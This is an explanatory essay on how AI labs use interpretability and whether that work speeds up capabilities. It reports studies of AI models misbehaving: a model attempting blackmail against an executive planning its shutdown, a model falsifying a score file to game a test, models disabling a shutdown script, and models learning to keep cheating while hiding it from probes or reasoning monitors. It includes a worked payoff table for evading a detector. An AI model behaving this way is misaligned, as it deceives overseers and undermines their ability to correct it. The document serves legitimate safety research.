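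Screening those transcripts uses interpretability to supervise training, whereas the Sonnet 4.5 audit examined a nearly finished model. If a flag leads engineers to a task that the model has learned to cheat on, fixing the task removes a source of dishonesty. It may also make training more productive, since a model that cheats learns less of the skill. A tool built to catch misbehaviour could then improve performance without anyone planning it. Measuring that effect would require knowing what Anthropic changed after each flag and how the next run went.

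### Basic research in 2026

Anthropic has kept funding work with less immediate practical use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model holds some concepts in a form it could put into words, and what it uses them for. They borrowed the idea of a "global workspace" from an influential theory in neuroscience, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once.

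Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activation *h* at one layer would alter what the model says later. To a first approximation, a matrix of derivatives captures this effect. The researchers averaged the matrix over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h_final is the activation at the last layer. They then read any activation as a ranked list of words by computing

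softmax(U · norm(J h)).

Here U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for every word in its vocabulary, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes the effects an activation has only in one text and keeps what it generally makes the model more likely to output.

The lists include words that the model does not write in its answer. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears on the list before it answers 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6. When they deleted the strongest patterns of this kind, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

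Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to study test awareness in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The unaltered model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs and said it was in a test in 71% of them. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "simulation", the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). It still refused on ethical grounds in the large majority of the altered runs. These results roughly match those of the 2025 audit, which used a different tool and scenario but the same model.

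Other examples used scenarios from the audit that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score. It edited the score file, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The paper appeared months after the release, so the example doesn't establish that Anthropic had these readings when it decided to release the model.

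Apart from safety, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) mostly discusses science. The company hoped that comparing models with brains would suggest hypotheses to neuroscientists, and it invited commentary from neuroscientists, philosophers and Nanda, who replicated some findings on an open model. The paper also discusses whether AI systems could be conscious, without claiming that Claude is. It does not present the work as a way to make Claude more capable.

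One experiment comes closer to that than the stated aims do. If a model reasons silently with words it might say, training it on what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it behaves when nobody asks. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 start on ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments and cut it off partway. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and had the model write an answer based on principles from the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. They trained Haiku 4.5 on those answers alone.

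On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's dishonesty score in reports about failed bug hunts fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody had asked it to reflect. On a second benchmark, where hidden instructions told the model to mislead users, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the ethical words that training had introduced inside the model raised the first score back to 0.22 and the second to 0.23.

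The paper calls this a "general-purpose" training technique. The reflections in the experiment concerned honesty, but the method would be the same if they concerned how to find a bug. The paper also cites related work in which training on written-out reasoning shaped how a model solved tasks, even after the text was gone. It leaves open how far the technique generalises and whether it could instil anything more specific than a habit of considering ethical principles. To improve capabilities, it would have to instil something more specific. Researchers could easily test whether it can, and the paper gives them the idea and a reason to expect it might work.

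Anthropic also released code for the core methods. One of its staff had said in 2023 that it weighs such releases against the risk of acceleration. If it did so here, it judged the release worthwhile, but its announcement does not discuss the question.

### Pressure on the team

In 2023, commenters on an online forum post about spillover from interpretability disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability researchers face pressure to help with capabilities. One participant guessed that the team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights useful for capabilities work. He thought that an organisation's incentives predict behaviour better than a team's stated intentions. In his experience, claims that a team has quite different goals from the rest of its organisation usually turn out wrong, unless the team is very independent and mostly remote.

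Another participant replied that he would be surprised if managers set the team's direction with capabilities in mind or judged the team by its capabilities results. He thought it more likely that the team had almost full autonomy and that the company shaped the team's work through hiring and culture. He acknowledged that the team might help capabilities indirectly, for instance by making it easier for Anthropic to recruit.

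The first participant then described a milder pressure than orders from above. He said researchers want to do work that excites the people around them, and he thought people at Anthropic were most excited by work directly connected to improving capabilities, which for him included "getting AIs to perform a wider range of economically useful tasks". He did not think this was the main pressure on the team, but he expected it to be substantial. According to a further comment, the team would be happy if its research made models much better understood but no smarter, while Anthropic supported the research partly because it might bring a competitive edge.

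Neither side produced internal documents or testimony from the team, so both argued from general views about how organisations work. The two main participants ended up closer than they began, since hiring and culture are also how colleagues' excitement would affect a researcher's choices. They still disagreed about how strong that influence is and whether commercial usefulness counts as capability.

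Under the first participant's broad definition, Amodei's 2025 plan to apply interpretability commercially is a plan to use it for capabilities. In the *Interpretability info sheet*, Anthropic also hoped to turn features up or down "to change, in a very precise way, the way the model behaves". That would meet the definition too if the company used this control to improve its products.

The published research gives the sceptic less support. The interpretability team showed that Anthropic's newest model looked better in tests than it was, and a team seeking praise from product engineers would have had more obvious projects to choose from. But Anthropic chooses what to publish and generally keeps its capabilities research private, so an interpretability project that led to a better model would be among the least likely to appear.

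The same selection makes it hard to find examples of restraint. System cards and papers describe work that Anthropic completed, so the absence of projects it declined, delayed or restricted for fear of spillover is not evidence that there were none. The company's release reviews do not help, since they concern publication, and a company that keeps its review criteria private is unlikely to announce that it refused a project and explain why.

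## Google DeepMind: choosing interpretability work by its usefulness

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. In December 2025, the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explained why it had spent the past year moving away from that goal. The team now judges its research by measurable results on tasks that matter for safety, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability.

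A lab that feared capabilities spillover might also have cut complete reverse-engineering. It would have good reason to drop that work first, because Olah once hoped it would let engineers design better networks deliberately. Whether DeepMind's cut reflects that fear depends on the team's reasons.

### Why the team gave up on complete understanding

Nanda worked under Olah at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind. In one of his early results, he explained how a small network did modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. By studying the network's parameters, he found that it represented numbers as waves and combined them with trigonometric identities, much as one adds two angles. Finding such a clean mechanism encouraged the hope that people might come to understand everything important in a large network. Nanda thought this would probably fail but was worth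 trying.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that he had moved from expecting a low chance of an enormous success to expecting a high chance of a moderate one. To show why a full explanation of a model's behaviour is difficult, he used the example of asking a model which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model seems to look up the fact, but the word "Jordan" alone also makes "basketball" a little more likely, as does basketball being a common sport. Something else keeps the answer in English. A full explanation would have to cover all of these small influences, and most behaviour involves far more of them.

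This undermines the most ambitious use of interpretability for safety, which is to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Such a guarantee would require understanding so much of the model that the unexplained part couldn't contain deception. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to provide one, and he doubts anything else will.

Reasoning models made the problem worse because they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, while most interpretability methods explain how a model produces a single token (a word or piece of a word). In a companion post on research areas, Google DeepMind estimated that a model with about 50 layers can perform around 100 steps in sequence while producing one token, but around 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. The model also picks each token partly at random, so a researcher who edits one sentence and has the model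 regenerate the rest may get a completely different argument.

### The lesson of the sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it hoped would turn any activation into a readable list of concepts. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations at a given level of sparsity, and its scores improved. But nobody could tell what a score meant for safety. Nanda asked whether an SAE would be good enough to catch deception if a model kept 90% of its performance when researchers replaced its activations with the SAE's version, or whether it would take 99%. He felt he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

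The work also used a lot of storage and computing power by the standards of the field. To help outside researchers, the team trained and released SAEs for Google's open model Gemma 2. According to Nanda, this took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3.

Part of the problem was that sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability. Nanda gives the example of a model that represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is elephant". Both features should be active on the word "elephant", but the training penalty is lower if the SAE folds the first-letter information into the elephant feature and uses only that one. Suppose each concept has strength 1, the two directions are at right angles, and the SAE keeps its own directions at length 1. Two separate features then add 2λ to the penalty, while one combined feature adds √2 λ, or about 1.4λ,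 and reconstructs the activation equally well. The other feature ends up meaning "starts with E, except for elephant", which doesn't help someone find every word starting with E. Researchers have since designed SAEs that suffer less from this.

The team learned more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse). When a jailbreak stops the model from refusing, the model's activations often still contain evidence that the request is harmful, which a probe can detect. The team predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, because readable features should capture the concept of harmfulness and ignore quirks of the training data.

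The prediction was mostly wrong. Linear probes did much better, and better than Nanda had expected of any technique. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, quoted a detection rate of 99.9%, which Nanda called technically true but less impressive than it sounds. The probes detected harmful prompts, which is much easier than detecting harmful intentions in the model, and nobody had yet tried hard to fool them.

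SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a model). They did well when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In an Anthropic exercise like the one Amodei described, teams hunted for a hidden goal planted in a model, and a team using SAEs won easily. The teams' data included some of the suspicious documents used to instil the goal, so some solutions came close to a clever text search, according to the December post. SAEs also beat existing methods at suggesting why readers click on some headlines more than others.

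In March 2025 the team published these findings as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Nanda said he had made the title slightly provocative to help shift the field's attention. The team still considered SAEs useful for discovery, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work going into them.

The evidence supports that decision better than it supports a general verdict on SAEs. A linear probe needs labelled examples, and the team's first set contained misleading patterns that the researchers had to find and remove before the probes did so well. People can collect and check examples of harmful requests, but perhaps not of deception by a future model, because they may not know which of its statements were lies. Nanda acknowledged that SAEs might reveal that deception is messier inside a model than researchers assume.

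This is a strong case by the standard for revealed choices. Google DeepMind reduced its work in an area in which it had invested heavily, and it wrote that it did so because the method had performed worse than others that needed fewer resources.

### How the team now chooses and tests its work

The new method starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well. Because researchers cannot study future models, they then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that tracks progress towards the goal. The team considers a proxy task good if succeeding at it would persuade the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

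One example is a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. A capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. The project's North Star was to control what a model learns despite such a cue. As a proxy task, the researchers trained a model on data in which every example contained a cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data.

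Several ideas failed. The one that worked was to find the directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept, and to delete them while training continued. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concept, this replaces each activation *h* with

*h* − V Vᵀ*h*.

The model then has to solve the training task without using that concept. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the narrow training that produced it. Wang and colleagues studied this effect at OpenAI.

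A proxy task can mislead researchers who optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that fires only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on the task but miss every model that lies without writing this. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how the task might diverge from the goal, and to replace the task when it does.

The team still allows exploration without a fixed task but sets a deadline, usually aiming for two weeks. Researchers start in a setting likely to resemble future systems, follow their curiosity, and then look for a measurable test of what they have found. If they cannot find one, they should usually try something else.

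Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin worked this way when they asked what training a model to reason actually teaches it. They compared a base model with its reasoning version, word by word, using the divergence

Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the base model give to each possible next word *w*. The largest differences occurred at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. Given the word "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well by itself. This suggested that the base model already knew how to backtrack and that training had mostly taught it when to. To test the idea, the researchers let the base model write, used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, and triggered backtracking with a steering vector. The combination recovered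 a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

For any task, the team first tries the simplest methods, such as rewording the prompt, reading the chain of thought, probing, and steering of the kind used in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Researchers should invent something more complicated only after these have failed.

In a talk the day after the posts appeared, Nanda described how the team picks projects. It starts with everything that might help AGI go well, then narrows this in turn to what seems to be on the critical path, what interpretability researchers are unusually good at, and what they can test on current models. He did not mention a filter for capabilities spillover.

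### The model that seemed to resist being shut down

The clearest use of the simplest-first rule concerns a test by Palisade Research, an organisation that demonstrates risky AI behaviour. A model works through ten easy maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it learns that the computer will shut down when it asks for the next problem, and it finds that it can disable the shutdown script. Some models disabled the script even after being told to allow the shutdown. This looked like the self-preservation instinct that safety researchers had long predicted.

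Senthooran Rajamanoharan, on Nanda's team, investigated using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He began by reading its chain of thought, where two explanations kept appearing. In one, the model reasoned that it had been told to solve ten problems and could not do so if it was switched off. In the other, it concluded that the shutdown script was the real puzzle because the set-up seemed so artificial.

He reworded the instructions to test whether a conflict between them caused the resistance. Resistance fell to zero when he told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and also when he told it that another model would finish the task.

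Another variant tests self-preservation more directly. The model was told that once it had finished, the operators would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one, and it was asked to let this happen. The deletion no longer threatened the task, so self-preservation was the only remaining reason to interfere, and the model did not interfere.

Nanda's team stopped there, without examining the model's internals. He found this "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques". He had suspected the behaviour was real self-preservation, while his manager had always thought the case was boring.

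The result is persuasive for Gemini but doesn't settle the question for every model. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the clarification. Nanda's team could not examine those models, so it could only guess that training on code makes them more likely to treat a script as a puzzle. Reading the chain of thought also works only while models reason in readable words. Nanda expected the method to remain useful for perhaps one to three more years.

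He cared about the case because safety researchers could lose credibility. If they tell executives that a confused model is dangerous, the executives may not listen when a model really is dangerous.

### The programme the team set itself

The companion post lists what the team wanted interpretability researchers to work on next. The first area is the "science of misalignment", which means establishing whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. The post also lists monitors that use little compute and run on every request, ways to stop models noticing that they are being tested, methods for explaining chains of thought, and AI agents that do interpretability research. The team also wanted researchers to influence training directly, as Casademunt and Juang had done.

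That is still the team's stated direction in its latest account of its plans. Its work published in 2026 fits that direction. János Kramár and Josh Engels, who led the 2026 paper on probes for Gemini, had both signed the December post. The team had also begun to use language models to search transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for odd behaviour. The searches turned up some awareness of being tested and signs of what looked like frustration.

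The broadest item on the list is applied interpretability, which means building tools that people outside the field use. The team was particularly interested in tools that make models safer, but wrote that this "isn't required". It reasoned that real users give honest feedback, and that a group that keeps making practical improvements to current models will probably have done something valuable by the time AGI arrives. Neither reason rules out a tool that mainly improves a product.

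### What the change might cost science

Some researchers object that a programme like this would never have produced the most important discoveries. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, a commenter called Richard asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of mechanics or evolution before developing the theories, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. He thought reasoning about impact and comparative advantage steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind most scientific breakthroughs.

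The team had anticipated this in its post. It agreed that basic science may produce the rare, very large successes and that some of the field should pursue it, though team members disagreed about how much. But it thought that researchers already do too much basic science because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably choose something more practical. At the two-week limit, researchers decide whether to continue, and they can carry on if they have promising ideas.

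The reply's success depends on how the field currently divides its effort, and the authors admitted they found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The history of SAEs supports both sides. The field over-invested in them, but the ambitious programme produced them, and the team now recommends them for discovery. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it is reasonable to think ambitious research is the best way to find practical tools, though he disagrees.

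Anthropic's interpretability research is another kind of counterexample. Jack Lindsey, who led the work on test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, told Nanda's team that objective tasks help him at the end of a project but not much during it. That work began with curiosity about what would happen if researchers steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Nanda's team accepted that this approach had been unusually successful. They attributed its success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, which few researchers elsewhere have and which leaves many easy discoveries to make.

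A blogger makes a narrower complaint in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. The pragmatic approach compares interpretability methods, which carry extra overhead, with methods that avoid it by never looking inside the model. The blogger argues that the research that survives will be whatever scores best on the metric, even if something else would have taught people more. The example is tools that translate activations into plain language. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The warning about metrics is fair, but Nanda's team also accepts predictions as proxy tasks, so understanding counts if it leads to a prediction that could fail. For example, a researcher who claims to understand a behaviour can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, and then check.

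### Whether spillover was among the reasons

The team gave three main reasons: pragmatic work is more useful, it suits what interpretability researchers are good at, and time may be short. The team considers AGI within two to five years likely enough that it favours work that produces useful results in that period, though it says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

The December post does not mention spillover among the reasons, in its main text or its footnotes. An appendix answers eight objections, none of which is that interpretability might advance capabilities. They include whether the team is giving up and whether it is trying to prove itself useful to Google, to which the team replied that it has a lot of autonomy. The companion post mentions the pace of capabilities research only as a reason to automate interpretability, so that it can keep up. The two drawbacks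 it lists for methods that influence training are that companies would have to change their training systems and that better data might work just as well.

The discussion below the post came closer to addressing capabilities risk. Richard wrote that engineering-style safety work can easily do harm, and that he could not tell whether much of the field, including evaluations and training on human feedback, was good or bad overall. He considered mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas that seemed robustly good. Someone worried that interpretability research also advances capabilities could rank it below evaluations and training on human feedback.

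A commenter called Rohin replied. He is almost certainly Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind whom the post credits with reaching many of its conclusions early. He accepted that any part of AI safety, including the more scientific parts, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expected the practical approaches together to reduce risk substantially.

The two claims are compatible. A hypothetical programme with a 90% chance of doing 2 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 5 units of harm would do 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 units of net good on average. On this view, a chance of spillover counts against a project and would rule it out only if the expected harm outweighed the benefits. But Shah was answering a general worry about work that backfires. He did not estimate how much of the risk comes from capabilities, or say that anyone at Google DeepMind had made such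 an estimate when choosing projects.

Another commenter came closest to making a spillover argument for the change of direction. The commenter suggested that curiosity had driven AI progress until commercial motives took over, and so hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. This would be a good argument for time limits and safety goals, but the team didn't use it. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, welcomed the pivot in the same discussion because he thought the old approach had predictably failed.

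In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Nanda whether interpretability could keep up once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Nanda replied that interpretability needs unusually little computing power because its researchers don't have to train language models. If AI makes research labour abundant, computing power will become the bottleneck, and the field that needs less of it should gain more. He also thought that coding assistants might already be speeding up interpretability more than frontier capabilities research. This argument about differential progress assumes that the two fields advance separately. If faster interpretability research also gives capabilities researchers more to use, the speedup may not be good for safety.

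### An analysis of spillover from proxy tasks

Nanda's team has not published a view on whether its new method makes spillover more or less likely, so the following is inference from the projects the team describes.

There is a good argument that the method makes spillover less likely. Researchers who stop trying to explain whole networks are less likely to find general principles that could inspire a new architecture. The simplest-first rule also favours techniques that model-builders already know. They would learn almost nothing about building a stronger model from a study like the one on shutdown, which consisted of reading a model's reasoning and rewording its instructions.

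However, a proxy task measures whether a technique works on a current model, which is what a product team wants to know before adopting it. Gains from such techniques would come sooner than any from reverse-engineering, and Google could use them in Gemini without waiting for publication.

| Project | What the researchers measured | Possible gain in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for harmful requests | Detection on unfamiliar jailbreaks | Little, unless a more dependable product counts |
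| Deleting a concept during training | Whether the model ignores a misleading cue | Stopping a model from learning shortcuts that weaken its general skills |
| Base model that backtracks on cue | Share of reasoning performance recovered | Clues to what reasoning training should concentrate on |
| Shutdown resistance | Whether rewording ends the resistance | Clearer instructions for AI agents |

The third project is the most striking because its proxy task was itself a measure of capability. The combined model had little practical advantage, since it still needed the reasoning model to decide when to backtrack. But the finding that a base model mainly lacks the ability to time steps such as backtracking could interest anyone who wants to train reasoning at lower cost. The second project carries a similar risk, because its method for stopping a model from learning to recognise its training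 environment could also stop it from learning any other unhelpful habit whose direction in the activations can be identified.

The change probably makes a large, slow gain from new architectures less likely and small, quick gains in training and reliability more likely. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether complete reverse-engineering would have succeeded. The team thinks it was far out of reach, and if they are right, giving it up prevented little capabilities spillover.

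Because the team routinely measures its work, part of the risk would be easy to check. A project that already trains a model on a proxy task could follow Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice and add a few ordinary benchmarks with little extra work. The researchers would then know if a method for removing unwanted behaviour also raised the model's maths or coding scores before they decided whether to develop it further.

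## OpenAI, Goodfire and the use of interpretability in training

Nanda's team treats practical results as evidence that its research is working. Goodfire's founders go further and see practical value as a reason to do interpretability rather than a drawback, because they believe that much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful. OpenAI has never made this claim as plainly, but its stated reasons for doing interpretability now include practical ones.

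### OpenAI's reasons, from 2020 to 2025

OpenAI's early interpretability work came from Olah's Clarity team, which published *Zoom In* in 2020. In it, the team made specific, testable claims about neural networks, hoping people would study the networks as natural scientists study the world.

By July 2023 OpenAI had a more definite plan for using interpretability. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. It planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Before relying on this AI, the team would search automatically for problems in its behaviour and internals. To test these checks, researchers would deliberately train misaligned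 models and see whether the checks caught them.

As in Anthropic's strategy, interpretability was therefore meant to show whether a model that seemed safe really was. The plan had a larger spillover risk than interpretability, because an AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too. OpenAI did not discuss that risk in the announcement.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. Leike, who then joined Anthropic, complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. His complaint was not about spillover from safety research.

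OpenAI continued its interpretability research, including the work by Wang and colleagues on the "toxic persona" feature. In November 2025, it announced a new attempt at complete reverse-engineering, a few weeks before Nanda's team explained why it had given up on that goal. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the attempt "a very ambitious bet". The company considered mechanistic interpretability less useful so far than a model's chain of thought, but warned that the chain of thought might stop being informative. It also said that mechanistic interpretability could in principle explain a model more completely and with fewer assumptions.

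Earlier researchers had tried to untangle networks after training. OpenAI's researchers instead trained language models that were less tangled from the start, using a design close to GPT-2's. They forced the great majority of the weights (the strengths of the connections between units) to be zero, which left each neuron with a few dozen connections instead of thousands. They then took a set of simple tasks and, for each one, cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do it.

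One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and they found a circuit that does this.

1. An early layer turns the opening mark into two signals. One registers that there is a quotation mark, and the other registers whether it is single or double.
2. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark again, ignoring the words in between.
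3. It copies the second signal to the end of the text, and the model writes the matching mark.

The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed only the circuit's few connections. They could only partly explain more complicated behaviour.

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero simplifies its circuits but makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

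The method's direct effect is thus the opposite of spillover. It could still cause spillover indirectly, because OpenAI hopes to find more efficient ways of training readable models, which might be easier to put into production, and to build tools that make future systems easier to "analyze, debug, and evaluate". OpenAI listed easier debugging as a benefit and did not say whether it had considered the spillover that could result.

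### What Goodfire sells and who paid for it

Goodfire, founded in 2024 according to Contrary Research, is a public benefit corporation, legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its first safety policy covered Ember, a product that lets customers change a model's behaviour by adjusting its features. Before the release, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful content, filtered what users could send and receive, and required researchers to apply for access to the removed features. These measures guard against misuse but don't address spillover.

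In April 2025, Goodfire announced a funding round in which Anthropic and other investors put in a total of $50 million. The same month, Amodei wrote of seeking a commercial advantage from interpretability.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists B Capital as the lead investor, along with Menlo Ventures, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt and others. It does not list Anthropic.

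Goodfire sells access to what it calls a "model design environment", a platform where its staff and customers use interpretability tools together to examine a model, change it and monitor it in use. Its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Goodfire also works on scientific discovery. It studied a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for detecting Alzheimer's. This use of interpretability resembles Olah's "microscope AI".

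The rest of Goodfire's business concerns how companies build models. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, says in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that interpretability should be core infrastructure for AI, with uses ranging from choosing training data to assuring safety. In effect, he wants to sell the kind of deliberate engineering that Olah expected to speed up capabilities.

In 2026 OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Altman was especially interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s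 Eye*. Cammarata had worked at OpenAI, where he co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and others. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted interpretability at least partly for diagnosis, but the purchase would also have given it Goodfire's methods for training models.

### Designing a model while it trains

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, who used to lead a research team at Google DeepMind, set out an approach he calls intentional design in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts of that the model keeps.

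His illustration is a text that does simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the model. At each position *t* in the text, let *g* be the gradient for the model's activation and let *zᵢ* be the activity of SAE feature *i*, whose direction is *dᵢ*. The feature's score is

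sᵢ = average over *t* of zᵢ (dᵢ · g).

A larger score means the text relates more strongly to that feature. The features have plain-language labels, so a developer can look through the list and find those related to pirates, as well as accidental ones, such as a habit of starting sentences with "So".

McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient eventually fails, because the data still rewards talking like a pirate and the model finds another way to represent it. He says other algorithms can make the selection without "fighting" the training signal. He imagines a language model eventually making the selection for every training example, guided by a written constitution.

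McGrath expects this to let developers align the training process itself and to let models learn from fewer examples, because a comment in plain language carries much more information than a score. He also expects a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement for the same computing power. That would be a gain in capabilities under any definition, and he offers it as a reason to do the work. The host of The Cognitive Revolution describes intentional design as a new pillar of Goodfire's research in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam.

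In its main result so far, Goodfire used interpretability in training to roughly halve how often a language model hallucinated (stated false things). A model that hallucinates less is both safer and a better product, so the gain counts as capabilities spillover only if capabilities include reliability.

McGrath knew that some safety researchers feared interpretability would help create superintelligence, through AI systems that improve themselves. He wrote that Goodfire was not trying to do this, because its scientific goals required only tools for understanding specialised models. In an online exchange after the essay appeared, he committed to this. But he would not promise to refuse the leading AI companies as customers. He said they might want monitoring tools, or methods that help alignment while producing a "small but bounded" gain in capabilities. He thought they would make bad customers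 anyway, since there are few of them and they could copy the methods themselves. His critic replied that they were more likely to buy Goodfire, and a few months later OpenAI was considering doing so.

### How a model learns to beat a detector

Most of the criticism of Goodfire concerned a different danger, that training a model against a probe can teach it to evade the probe. Suppose a probe detects cheating from a model's activations, and developers train the model to keep the probe's score low. Training then rewards the model for not cheating, but also for cheating while representing it in a way the probe doesn't pick up. A linear probe computes *w* · *h*, where *w* is a fixed direction and *h* is the model's activation vector, so information that moves to a direction at right angles to *w* no longer affects the score.

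In a made-up example, cheating earns the model 10 points, honest work earns 7, and the probe subtracts 6 points when it detects cheating. Cheating therefore scores higher than honest work only when the probe misses it.

| What the model does | Score if hiding costs 1 | Score if hiding costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats openly | 4 | 4 |
| Works honestly | 7 | 7 |
| Cheats and hides it from the probe | 9 | 6 |

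The technique works as the developers intended when cheating is hard to hide from the probe. If hiding is easy, training produces a model that still cheats but that the probe no longer detects, which leaves the developers worse off than before.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model's written reasoning for mentioning plans to cheat, the model stopped mentioning them but kept cheating. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of frontier models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on signals such as written reasoning "the most forbidden technique", and critics applied the phrase to Goodfire.

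McGrath's answer is to make hiding harder. In the hallucination work, the probe read activations from a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained could affect them only through the text it wrote. It could still learn to phrase false statements in ways the probe would miss. Goodfire reports that the method held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still detected hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but a hallucinating model is usually just wrong, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that has something to gain from deceiving its developers.

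### The argument over doing the research

Nanda defended this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argued that safety depends on training models to behave well where good behaviour is hard to specify, and that some things may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it acted well only because it knew it was being watched. Developers already train on outward behaviour, which is also an imperfect measure of what they want. He saw no basic reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, since which of them holds up under training is an empirical question.

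He expected the technique to work best when a model has several ways to do well and developers only need to nudge it towards one of them. In terms of the table, honest work would earn nearly as much as cheating, so even a modest disadvantage to hiding would be enough. Casademunt and Juang's project, which deleted unwanted concepts during training, was of this type.

A critic in the discussion objected that a detector held out of training matters more than Nanda allowed. If training on behaviour teaches a model to look good, researchers can still check its reasoning, and then its internals. If they also train on the internals and the warning signs disappear, they may have no way left to tell a good model from one that hides better. Amodei made the same point when he compared interpretability to a test set.

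Nanda replied that "internals" covers many techniques, so a more complex probe may still work if training defeats a linear one. He also doubted that interpretability was yet good enough to serve as a test set, and regarded Anthropic's use of it in its system cards as experimental. McGrath proposed using faster tools such as SAEs for training and slower, more thorough ones for the final check. He admitted that this was hypothetical, and that tools that share assumptions about how models represent things might fail together.

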